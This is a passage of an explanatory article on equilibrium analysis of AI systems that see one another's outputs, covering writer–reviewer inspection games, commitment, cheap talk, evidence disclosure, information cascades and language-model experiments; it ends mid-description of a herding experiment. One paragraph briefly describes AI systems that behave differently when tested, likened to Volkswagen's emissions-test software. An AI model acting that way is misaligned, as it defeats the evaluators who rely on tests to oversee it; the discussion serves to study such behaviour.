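# Equilibrium analysis of AI systems that observe one another's outputs

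## What are the players, and what can each of them see?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result for each party depends on what the others do. Mathematicians and economists developed it mostly to study people, firms and states, but it now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems increasingly work on what other AI systems produce. For example, one language model writes a program and another reviews it, one model argues for an answer and another decides whether to accept it, or a buyer's agent haggles with a seller's agent. Equilibrium analysis predicts how the parties will end up behaving by looking for combinations of behaviour in which no party has a reason to change what it does.

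The prediction depends on what each system can see of the other. A system may see nothing, or it may see a single *output* from the other system, such as an answer, a message, a score or an action. It may instead see the other system's *policy*, the full rule that system uses to turn inputs into outputs. Game theorists call a policy a strategy.

Seeing an opponent's output can help a player much more than knowing its policy. In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin, and one wins if the faces match, the other if they differ. Knowing that the opponent picks heads at random half the time gives a player no advantage, but a player who sees the opponent's coin before choosing wins every round. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that helps police at Los Angeles International Airport randomise their road checkpoints and dog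 patrols. The system is designed for an attacker who has watched the airport and knows the probabilities (the policy), but not where the dogs will be today (the output).

### A writer and a reviewer

A small example can illustrate most of the theory. A writer produces a piece of work either carefully, which lowers its payoff by 2, or quickly, which doesn't lower it. It gains 3 if the reviewer accepts the work. The reviewer can check the work, which lowers its own payoff by 1 and always catches quick work, or pass it unchecked. If it passes quick work, it loses 4. The reviewer always accepts careful work. The table lists the writer's payoff first and the reviewer's second.

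| | Reviewer checks | Reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Writer works carefully** | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| **Writer works quickly** | 0, −1 | 3, −4 |

The example is an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may want to conceal a violation. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys games of this kind.

Solving a game requires knowing the players' payoffs. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, illustrates this with a British television show in which two contestants each choose to split or steal a prize of $100,000. If both steal, neither gets anything. A contestant who cares only about money never does worse by stealing, but one who puts fairness first may prefer to split, and we cannot tell from the prizes alone which kind of contestant is playing. An AI system's payoffs usually represent something people have set, such as a training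 reward, but *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that an agent's preferences change during the game, because the agent alters them for its own purposes or because people reprogram it.

### When the reviewer sees nothing

Suppose the reviewer cannot tell careful work from quick work by reading it. In game theory, "the writer was careful" and "the writer was quick" are then two points in the same *information set*, a collection of decision points that a player cannot tell apart. The reviewer must follow the same rule at both. The text a language model can read when it answers determines its information sets, so two situations that present identical text belong to the same set, however different they are in the world.

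A *dominant strategy* is a policy that does at least as well as any other, whatever the other players do, so a player who has one can ignore them. If checking used no resources, checking everything would be a dominant strategy for the reviewer. A less obvious example is bidding one's true value in a Vickrey auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, had ten open-weight language models play this auction and four other games. One of the smallest, Granite 4.1 with 3 billion parameters, always bid its true value and had the highest average score, narrowly ahead of a model with 70 billion.

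When checking lowers the reviewer's payoff by 1, neither the writer nor the reviewer has a dominant strategy. Each needs a *best response*, a policy that earns it the most given the other's policy. If the writer is always careful, the reviewer should pass everything to avoid the loss from checking. But if the reviewer passes everything, the writer should work quickly and earn 3 instead of 1. The reviewer should then check, since −1 is better than −4, and once the reviewer always checks, the writer should go back to careful work, since 1 is better than 0. For every pair of fixed choices, one of the two players would do better by switching.

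A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one if players may randomise. In this game, equilibrium requires them to randomise. A player randomises only between options with the same expected payoff, since otherwise it would always choose the better one, and this condition fixes both probabilities.

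Let *q* be the probability that the writer works quickly. Checking gives the reviewer −1 and passing gives it −4*q* on average. The two are equal when *q* = 1/4. Let *c* be the probability that the reviewer checks. Careful work gives the writer 1, and quick work gives it 3(1 − *c*) on average, because quick work earns 3 only when the reviewer doesn't check. These are equal when *c* = 2/3. So the writer works quickly a quarter of the time, the reviewer checks two thirds of the time, and one piece in twelve is quick work that the reviewer passes unchecked. The writer's average payoff is 1 and the reviewer's is −1.

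That is a poor result for the reviewer, which could guarantee itself −1 by checking everything. The equilibrium's response to incentives may also look backwards. If the reviewer's loss doubles from 4 to 8, the reviewer still checks two thirds of the time, because its rate has to keep the writer indifferent and the writer's payoffs have not changed. The writer instead cuts its rate of quick work from 1/4 to 1/8.

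### When the reviewer sees the output

In a variant of this game, the reviewer sees the quality of the work before it decides. Seeing the quality doesn't reduce the reviewer's payoff, but sending work back still requires a check, which reduces it by 1. The reviewer now has two information sets with one point in each, so its policy can treat quick and careful work differently.

*Backward induction* solves games like this one by starting from the last move. If the work is quick, the reviewer checks it, because checking gives the reviewer −1 and passing gives −4. If the work is careful, the reviewer passes it, because checking gives −1 and passing gives 0. The writer can therefore predict that it will get 0 for quick work and 1 for careful work, so it works carefully. The reviewer then passes the work and gets 0. The writer still gets 1, so letting the reviewer see the output has not lowered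 the writer's payoff.

Backward induction also removes equilibria that rest on empty threats. Suppose checking loses the reviewer 5 instead of 1, while passing quick work loses it 4, and the reviewer threatens to check any quick work anyway. If the writer believes the threat, it works carefully, and the reviewer never has to act on it. Neither side gains by changing its policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But a reviewer actually faced with quick work would pass it, because checking would lose more. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium that remains one after every fully observed sequence of earlier moves, which excludes such cases. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of this example, the writer works quickly and the reviewer lets the work through.

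When the reviewer cannot see the quality of the work, there is no later point at which both sides know what has happened, so subgame perfection adds nothing to Nash equilibrium. Game theorists then use *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which specifies both policies and beliefs. Each player acts optimally given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow from what it saw by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence, wherever that rule applies. The rule is undefined for events to which the policies assign probability zero, so beliefs about moves that nobody makes are only partly constrained, and some equilibria depend on those beliefs.

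When the reviewer gets a hint about the work, its decision to check depends on what it believes after seeing the hint. Suppose, as before, that a check lowers the reviewer's payoff by 1, and that quick work shows a telltale flaw half of the time and careful work never does. A reviewer that sees a flaw is certain that the work is quick, and checks it. If it sees no flaw, it should believe that the work is quick with probability (*q*/2) / (1 − *q*/2). It is indifferent between checking and passing when this belief equals 1/4, which happens at *q* = 2/5. The writer gets 3 from quick work only if no flaw shows and no check follows. If the reviewer checks clean-looking work with probability *c*, the writer is indifferent between quick and careful work when 3 × 1/2 × (1 − *c*) = 1, where 1 is the payoff from careful work. The reviewer therefore checks a third of the clean-looking work.

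The reviewer's payoff is still −1. It saves on checks, but the writer now works quickly 40 per cent of the time instead of 25, and the extra losses exactly cancel the saving. The hint helps the reviewer only when the flaw appears in more than two thirds of quick work. Quick work then gives the writer a payoff below 1 even if nobody checks the clean-looking pieces, so the writer switches to careful work and the reviewer's payoff jumps from −1 to 0.

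### When the writer sees the reviewer's policy

Suppose the quality of the work is hidden again, but the reviewer announces a rate of checking and binds itself to it. In game theory, *commitment* means fixing a policy or an answer in advance so that it cannot be revised later. A *Stackelberg equilibrium*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, is the outcome when a leader fixes its policy first and a follower responds optimally to it. It is again found by backward induction, with the choice of a whole policy as the first move.

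The writer compares 1 from careful work with 3(1 − *c*) from quick work. If the reviewer commits to any rate below two thirds, the writer always works quickly, and the reviewer gets −*c* − 4(1 − *c*), which is worse than −2. At any rate above two thirds the writer is always careful, and the reviewer pays only for its checks, −*c*. The best commitment is therefore a rate just over two thirds, for a payoff of about −2/3. (At exactly two thirds the writer is indifferent, and the usual definition assumes that ties go the leader's way.)

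The reviewer checks at almost the same rate as in the Nash equilibrium but gets −2/3 instead of −1, because the share of quick work has fallen from a quarter to zero. This gain depends entirely on the reviewer being unable to change its checking rate. Since all the work is now careful, every check is wasted, and a reviewer that could reconsider would stop checking.

Suppose instead that the writer leads, committing to work quickly just under a quarter of the time. If the reviewer knows this but cannot tell which pieces are quick, it does best to pass everything. The writer then averages about 1.5 instead of 1, and the reviewer again gets about −1.

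Von Stengel and Zamir proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010) that in a two-player game, a leader that can commit to a randomised policy does at least as well as it does in Nash equilibrium, when its equilibrium payoffs are compared as sets. According to their earlier report, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), the result fails with three or more players, which matters for any pipeline with more than two systems. Commitment can even make it worthwhile to give up a dominant strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a game in which one action always gives the first player a payoff 1 higher than the alternative. If both players move at once, the first player takes that action and gets 1. If it instead commits to the worse action half of the time, the second player changes its own choice, and the first player gets 2.5 on average.

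The players also need different knowledge under the two concepts. In the Nash equilibrium, the writer needs to know the reviewer's payoffs, because the quarter came from the reviewer's costs. In the Stackelberg model, the writer sees the reviewer's policy and can respond without knowing those payoffs. The reviewer, as leader, still needs to know the writer's payoffs to find the two-thirds threshold. Korzhyk and colleagues suspect that deployed security systems use the Stackelberg model partly because the follower needs to know less.

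A writer could estimate a reviewer's policy from a log of past decisions, but a few decisions give only a rough estimate. If the reviewer checks two thirds of the time, an estimate from ten decisions has a standard error of about 0.15, which is too large to distinguish two thirds from one half with any confidence. A hundred decisions reduce it to about 0.05. Mammadli and colleagues had the same problem when they compared the play of language models, and needed about 150 repetitions before the number of differences they could detect levelled off. Inspecting the policy directly is quicker. *An Economy of AI Agents* points out that AI agents may be able to base their play on one another's source code, which leads to program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium among programs that read each other before acting.

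### When one side's gain is the other's loss

In a *zero-sum* game the players' payoffs always add up to zero. A cautious player can use a *maximin* policy, which makes its own worst case as good as possible, or a *minimax* policy, which keeps the opponent's best case as low as possible. In zero-sum games with two players and finitely many choices, as Korzhyk and colleagues note, maximin, minimax, Nash and Stackelberg all give the same answer. Equilibrium policies are also interchangeable, so if the game has several equilibria, a player can take its policy from any of them without knowing which one the opponent is using.

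If the writer is hostile, so that its payoff is exactly the reviewer's loss, the reviewer's best policy is to check everything, which guarantees it −1. If it checked less often, the writer could do quick work and cause it a larger loss. The reviewer gets −1 whether it announces its policy or keeps it secret, so it no longer gains from commitment. Commitment helped in the original example because both sides had something to gain from careful work.

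In games that are not zero-sum, the policy that minimizes the opponent's payoff can differ from the one that maximizes a player's own worst-case payoff. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a defender with one guard and three targets that are worth the same to an attacker but different amounts to the defender. The defender minimizes the attacker's payoff by guarding each target with probability 1/3, but maximizes its own worst-case payoff by guarding them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. A minimax argument about two AI systems therefore requires first showing that their payoffs are opposed.

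### A run, a set of weights or a developer

A player does not need to have a mind. Bonanno notes that the players in evolutionary biology are organisms that do not think, and Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, require only that an AI system behave *as if* it reasoned strategically. They compare such a system to the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. But if the reviewer is a language model, it is still an open question what "reviewer" refers to.

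The reviewer could be a single run of the model, which begins with a prompt and ends with a verdict. A run normally has no memory of earlier runs and cannot bind later ones. If each run decides anew whether to check, the reviewer cannot commit to checking, and the predicted outcome is the Nash equilibrium, with its payoff of −1.

It could also be the trained weights, the numbers that training produces and every run shares. They fix a policy before any writer submits. If writers can learn that policy, and nobody secretly replaces the weights, the reviewer is a Stackelberg leader and can achieve −2/3.

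The player can also be the developer, who chooses the weights, the prompt and the training reward. Conitzer (2019) observes in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* that whoever designs the algorithm has a strong form of commitment power. A developer can also change the payoffs, for instance by making checks so easy that checking everything becomes close to a dominant strategy.

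Conitzer treats the boundary of an agent as a design choice. Self-driving cars of one make may share data and software updates and so look like a single system, but each owner may expect their car to put its own passengers first. Parts of a system that share no information may count as several agents. Kovařík and colleagues instead model the tested copy and the deployed copy of a system as one player with imperfect recall, meaning that it cannot remember what it did or knew earlier in the game.

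The choice of who counts as a player can reverse a prediction. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) treats the company whose model advises many clients as the player, and assumes that it maximises its clients' total payoff. In the paper's example, clients meet at random in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which defecting is dominant for each player although both would do better if both cooperated. Mutual cooperation gives each client −2 and mutual defection gives each −4. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. One provider advises 90 per cent of the clients and a rival advises the rest. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells all its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet one another, and the small one tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients average −2.3 and the small one's average −0.4. If the large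 provider switched to defection, its clients would average −4.

None of this happens if each provider advises only one role. Shaki and colleagues prove that the outcomes are then exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. If one company advises all the writers and another advises all the reviewers, the rate of quick work stays at a quarter and the rate of checking at two thirds. If a single company advises both roles and maximises the sum of their payoffs, it does best with careful work and no checks, for a total of 1, compared with 0 at the Nash equilibrium. The model describes what providers may do in future more than what they do now. It assumes that clients follow their provider's instructions, and Shaki and colleagues say that today's systems typically serve each user separately.

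The business that chooses a ready-made model may also be a player. Mammadli and colleagues separate a base game, which the models play, from a meta game among the deployers who select them, and in their experiments the choice of model strongly affected behaviour. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare (keep going). The 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 4.1 dared in 96 per cent of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. A deployer sees its own results but neither the opponent's model nor its moves. In single runs of 300 rounds, the best of the automatic selection methods that had to learn under those conditions was a simple one that tracked only how well each model had scored. It still did worse than choosing the best model once and keeping it.

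## What can a later system learn from an earlier system's message?

In many pipelines, the later system's only information is what the earlier system chooses to write. Suppose a garage's AI agent inspects a car, learns its condition, and sends a message to the owner's agent, which decides how much of a repair budget to spend. The garage's agent also has a bias: its goal is for the owner to spend somewhat more than the car needs. Economists call its message *cheap talk* because it is free to send and the owner's agent cannot check it.

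The owner's agent knows which message arrived but not what condition the car is in. The two sides therefore never both know everything that has happened, and subgame perfection rules out no equilibria. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium fits better because it requires the owner's agent to work out what the message implies about the car, given the sender's policy, and then choose the best spending for that belief.

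Bayes' rule does not determine what a receiver should believe after a message that the sender's policy never uses. A 2025 game theory lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains why this hardly matters in cheap talk, where all messages are free to send. The receiver can treat an unexpected message as if it were one of the expected ones, so the sender gains nothing by sending it. This does not work when signals are costly. If an employer treated applicants without a degree as if they had one, nobody would have a reason to get the degree.

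There is always a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the later system learns nothing from the message. If the garage's agent sends the same message whatever it finds, the owner's agent does best to ignore it and spend the amount that suits an average car. If the owner's agent ignores every message, the garage's agent has no reason to change what it sends. This equilibrium exists even when the two systems have exactly the same goal. Equilibrium analysis can therefore set an upper limit on how much a later system learns, but it cannot guarantee that the system learns anything.

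### How much a biased sender can reveal

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. In its best-known version, the state *t* is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees *t* and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action *a*. The receiver's payoff is −(*a* − *t*)², which is highest when the action equals the state. The sender's payoff is −(*a* − *t* − *b*)², which is highest when the action exceeds the state by *b*, the sender's bias. Both players know *b*. The receiver's best action is the average value of *t* given the message.

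Full honesty is not an equilibrium. Suppose the state is 0.40 and the sender wants an action 0.05 higher (*b* = 0.05). If the receiver believed every report, the sender would report 0.45 and get the action it wants. A receiver that expects this subtracts 0.05, which gives the sender a reason to add 0.10, so the exaggeration never reaches a stable level.

Vaguer messages can be credible. Suppose the sender reports only whether the state is below or above some cut *x*. The receiver chooses the midpoint of the interval, which is *x*/2 after "low" and (1 + *x*)/2 after "high". A sender whose state is exactly at the cut must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise senders just to one side of it would switch. Its ideal action, *x* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the receiver's two actions:

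*x* + *b* = (2*x* + 1)/4, which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

When *b* is 1/4 or more, there is no room for a cut between 0 and 1, and only babbling remains.

When there are more intervals, the same condition applies at every cut and makes each interval 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are *N* intervals and the first has length *L*, the lengths add up to *NL* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1). This sum must equal 1, so *L* can be positive only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1.

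For *b* = 1/20, this allows three intervals but not four. The first has length (1 − 6/10)/3 = 2/15, and the second and third are longer than the first by 1/5 and 2/5. The cuts are therefore at 2/15 and 7/15, and the receiver's actions are 1/15, 3/10 and 11/15. At the first cut, the sender's ideal action is 2/15 + 1/20 = 11/60, which is 7/60 from both 1/15 and 3/10.

The intervals widen towards the top because the sender always has an incentive to claim a higher state. A wide upper interval has a midpoint far above its lower end, so a sender whose state is just below the cut would overshoot its own ideal by claiming that the state is in that interval. In this equilibrium, the receiver knows the sender's policy and interprets each message correctly, so it isn't deceived, but the messages leave out detail that both sides could have used.

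Equilibria with one and two intervals also exist at *b* = 1/20. The receiver's average squared error is 0.083 with one interval, 0.023 with two and 0.016 with three. The sender's average loss is always the receiver's plus *b*², so both players prefer three intervals before the sender sees the state. Crawford and Sobel proved under more general assumptions that both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, and that equilibrium messages reveal only which interval contains the state. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.

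The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several biases. The typical error is the square root of the receiver's average squared error.

| Bias *b* | Intervals | Cuts | Receiver's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
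| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

Even a small conflict of interest makes the message much less informative. With a bias of 0.01, the receiver's typical error is almost six times the bias. Doubling the number of intervals requires cutting the bias to roughly a quarter of its size.

This also hurts the sender. At *b* = 1/20, it would lose only 0.0025 on average if it could commit to full honesty, compared with about 0.018 in the best equilibrium. But once it has seen the state, it gains by exaggerating to a receiver that believes it.

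### Evidence that the sender can withhold but not fake

The garage's agent might instead be able to attach a test log that it cannot forge. In games like this, the sender can withhold its evidence but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* credits Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom with starting the study of these games in 1981.

Suppose the garage's agent shows no log for a range of conditions. The owner's agent then spends the average amount that cars in that range need. If a car needs more than this average, the garage's agent shows the log because doing so raises spending. The average for the remaining cars then falls, which gives the agent a reason to show the log for some of those too. This continues until the agent withholds the log only when a car needs nothing. Economists call this *unravelling*. The receiver learns the state however large the bias is, even when cheap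 talk would have conveyed nothing.

The argument requires the receiver to know that the sender has evidence. Suppose a log exists half the time, and the sender always wants a higher action. The sender then shows any log with a state above a cutoff of about 0.41 and hides the rest. The receiver responds to silence with an action of 0.41, because the average state when the sender is silent equals the cutoff. If logs exist 90 per cent of the time, the cutoff falls to 0.24. A later system can therefore infer more from a missing test result if it knows that the earlier system ran the test.

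### A second sender

The owner's agent could also ask two garages. Suppose both know the car's condition, both want the owner to spend too much, and they report at the same time. The owner's agent can make it a rule to spend the lower of the two figures. If one garage is honest, the other cannot raise spending by exaggerating and does not want to lower it, so it is an equilibrium for both to be honest.

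The rule fails if the second garage sees the first one's report. The first can then exaggerate slightly, and the second gains by repeating the inflated figure instead of correcting it. In *A model of expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan proved that no perfect Bayesian equilibrium reveals all the information when a decision maker consults two experts one after the other. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In the latter case, allowing rebuttal can lead to full revelation.

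Simultaneous reports are less safe if both senders are copies of one model. The argument for honesty applies only when one sender changes its policy, but a change to the shared weights alters both policies at once. If both copies started to add 0.05, the lower-figure rule would fail.

Battaglini (2002) proved in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that two senders can generally reveal all their information when the receiver has several things to decide, which is not generally possible when there is only one. For example, suppose one garage sells engine parts and exaggerates only engine problems, while another sells brakes and exaggerates only brake problems. The car owner's agent can ask the engine seller about the brakes and the brake seller about the engine. Each garage's report then affects only a decision on which it and the owner agree.

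These results assume that the senders have identical information. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) proves that a receiver cannot fully learn the state even by combining messages from arbitrarily many senders.

### Language models as senders

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the sender's role in the Crawford–Sobel game. Each prompt stated the payoffs, the bias and the true state to six decimal places, and asked for one short message. The main design used 200 states, five biases and three framings (neutral, focused on the model's own payoff, and focused on honesty). With later additions, the team collected 39,569 responses.

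The receiver was a statistical procedure that estimated the state from each message after being fitted to other messages from the same model. The team then measured the share of the uncertainty about the state that the messages removed, from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. The averages below exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 per cent of its responses.

| Bias *b* | Most informative equilibrium | Language models |
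|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as the equilibrium allows. The models generally reported the state plus their own bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A payoff framing and an honesty framing produced almost the same results.

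Adding the bias is a best response to a receiver that believes every number, because it would move that receiver exactly as far as the sender wants. The fitted receiver subtracted the bias, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. In laboratory versions of this game, people also tend to reveal more than the equilibrium predicts. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes a pattern of credulity in which human receivers give messages too much weight even though they know the sender's incentives. A language model that takes another model's estimate at face value would make the same mistake.

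A receiver fitted to the sender's whole policy effectively makes the sender a Stackelberg leader, and with these payoffs a leader does best by revealing everything. At a bias of 0.12, the sender's average loss is 0.0144 under full revelation and 0.0496 under the equilibrium partition. The results are therefore not evidence that the models played badly. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot show what the models would do if the sender benefited from being vague.

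To test whether the models could produce the equilibrium messages, an additional condition gave them the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 ranged from 20 to 64 per cent. The four models without extended reasoning almost never named a correct interval. Following the hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

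A correct interval doesn't prove that a model worked out the equilibrium, since the formula is standard and probably appears in training data. As a control, the team told the models there were two more intervals than the correct number, although no equilibrium with that many exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and named an interval from the true partition in 9 to 35 per cent of messages. No other model did so in more than 2 per cent. GPT-5.5 tended to accept the false number and send bare labels such as "Interval 9", so it might have succeeded with the correct hint by building a partition for whatever number it received.

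The experiment also showed that a receiver can easily lose information that a message contains. The original procedure took the first number in each message as an estimate of the state, so it treated "Interval 7" as 7 and a range from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval partition in 80 per cent of its messages, but the procedure classified it as using only two intervals. The team caught the error by checking the text of the messages. A receiver that relied only on text embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers, did badly even with plain numerals and made nearly full revelation look like babbling.

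The receiver was not a language model, so these results don't show what two models would do if each adapted to the other. Other experiments use language models on both sides, but in different games. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) studies messages in repeated games without private information, and *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) builds on a theory in which the sender commits to a policy in advance.

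*Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) lets both sides learn, although its players are agents in a simple simulated environment. The sender recommends where the receiver should go. The receiver collects apples, while the sender increasingly prefers diamonds. As their goals diverged, the sender less often gave the advice that was best for the receiver. The sender typically recommended only what served itself when the receiver could see little of its surroundings, but its advice followed the receiver's interests more closely when the receiver could see more.

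## When does seeing earlier answers make a group less accurate?

The garage's agent had a reason to exaggerate. But even when every member of a group wants the right answer and reports honestly, the group can get it wrong just because its members see one another's answers.

Suppose AI reviewers decide one after another whether a program is safe. At the start, the program is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each reviewer runs its own test, which is right 70 per cent of the time and independent of the other tests, and then posts a verdict. Later reviewers see the earlier verdicts but not the test results. A reviewer gains only if its own verdict is right.

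### How copying starts

The first reviewer posts its test result as its verdict. The second reviewer posts the same verdict if its own test agrees. If its test disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we assume that an indifferent reviewer follows its own test. The first two verdicts therefore reveal the first two test results.

Suppose both verdicts are "safe" and the third reviewer's test result is "unsafe". That result cancels one of the two earlier "safe" results, and the remaining one implies a 0.7 probability that the program is safe. The third reviewer therefore posts "safe" whatever its test shows. The fourth can work this out, so it learns nothing from the third verdict and faces the same choice, as does everyone after it. This is an *information cascade*, a run of decisions in which each player ignores its own evidence and copies earlier choices. If the first two verdicts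 differ, they cancel out and the third reviewer is in the same position as the first. Copying begins once one verdict has been posted two more times than the other.

We can calculate how often the group goes wrong by taking the reviewers in pairs. Both tests are right with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09. Otherwise, with probability 0.42, they disagree and the next pair starts over. The group therefore settles permanently on the wrong verdict with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16 per cent. Cascades start quickly, and the chance that ten reviewers pass without one is 0.42⁵, or about 1 per cent.

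Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch introduced this model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), and Abhijit Banerjee published a related one the same year. In their version, an indifferent player tosses a coin. This raises the probability of a wrong cascade to about 25 per cent, because two players may then give the same verdict even when their private signals disagree. *Markovian Analysis of Information Cascades with Fake Agents* (2024) uses the tie-breaking rule adopted here.

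The table compares the last reviewer in a queue with a majority vote among reviewers who cannot see one another's verdicts.

| Number of reviewers | Last reviewer in the queue is right | Majority of independent reviewers is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 78% |
| 5 | 82% | 84% |
| 11 | 84% | 92% |
| 21 | 84% | 97% |

A reviewer late in the queue is more accurate than it would be alone, so it is right to look at the earlier verdicts. But the queue is never much more accurate than five independent voters, however long it gets.

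### Why rational players keep copying

If a reviewer in a cascade gets a test result that contradicts the others, it would be right only 30 per cent of the time by following that result. Posting the result would help later reviewers, but the reviewer gains nothing from their success. Economists call this an *information externality*.

The cascade is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. No reviewer's payoff depends on what happens after its turn, so none has a reason to post a misleading verdict. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what later reviewers should believe when one breaks with a cascade, just as it doesn't for unexpected messages in cheap talk. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that later players treat a player who deviates as if it had copied like the rest. Other beliefs would support the same cascades, because the deviating reviewer would still lose accuracy.

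The result depends on whether the player is each reviewer or the developer who runs them all. If the reviewers are runs of one model, and its developer wants as many correct verdicts as possible, the developer can make the first 21 runs answer without seeing any earlier answers. Every later run can then follow the majority of those 21 and be right 97 per cent of the time. In a queue of a thousand, that gives about 968 correct verdicts on average, compared with about 844 when each run maximises its own accuracy.

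### What prevents or breaks a cascade

If reviewers could see earlier test results as well as verdicts, evidence would keep accumulating and the group would eventually settle on the truth. Richer answers can also help, according to the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021). If each reviewer posted an exact probability, every test would move the number a little, and the next reviewer could work out the result from the change. Banerjee's model is an exception because its players choose any number between 0 and 1 but gain only by hitting the true value exactly. Someone else's number might be exactly right, but a number close to it almost certainly isn't, so players copy the number without adjusting it.

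Very strong private evidence can also overturn a cascade. *Herding with Multiple States* (2026) reports that, with two possible states and finitely many actions, whether a group learns the truth depends on whether private signals can be arbitrarily strong. In the example, no single test is strong enough to outweigh a lead of two.

Cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence. A thousand identical verdicts may reflect only two test results, and publishing one contrary result of the same quality is enough to make the next reviewer use its own test result. A system that reads a long unanimous log should therefore not count every entry as separate evidence.

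Giving the first reviewer better information can make the group less accurate. If the first reviewer's test is right 71 per cent of the time and the others' 70, the second reviewer defers to the first, and so does everyone after. The whole queue is then right 71 per cent of the time, instead of the 84 per cent it would reach if every test were right 70 per cent of the time. According to the survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, which avoids this problem. By the same reasoning, the strongest model in a pipeline should answer last.

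### How much weight language models give to others

*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that a sequence of language-model agents herds in finite time if the agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Whether real models do so has to be tested.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine models by giving them a private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, all equally reliable. A perfect Bayesian would give each source a weight of 1. When the sources were right 67 or 70 per cent of the time, the models gave both kinds of evidence too little weight. When the sources were right only 55 per cent of the time, the models gave the advisers a weight above 1.55 and their own clue 0.81. A model with those weights would copy the first answer it saw, even if its own clue disagreed. If such models answered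 in turn, all their answers would therefore depend on the first model's clue.

People tend to err in the other direction. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites an analysis of many cascade experiments in which people followed their own information more often than was best for them. That bias helps those who come later, because earlier answers continue to reflect private evidence. But the experiment with language models fixed the advisers' answers in advance, so it measured only a single step of a cascade.

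### An experiment with 168,480 agents

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a chain of agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapting Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people in separate online "worlds" could download unfamiliar songs. In the new version, each agent saw 48 song titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. The songs were newly generated, so the models could not know them from training.

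The experiment ran 17 separate worlds for each of 13 models. In one world, 1,440 agents chose songs without seeing anyone else's recommendations. In the other 16, each with 720 agents, every agent saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. Eight of those 16 worlds also sorted the songs by that number. The counts started at zero in every world, so differences between worlds with the same model and rules show how much the outcome depends on early choices.

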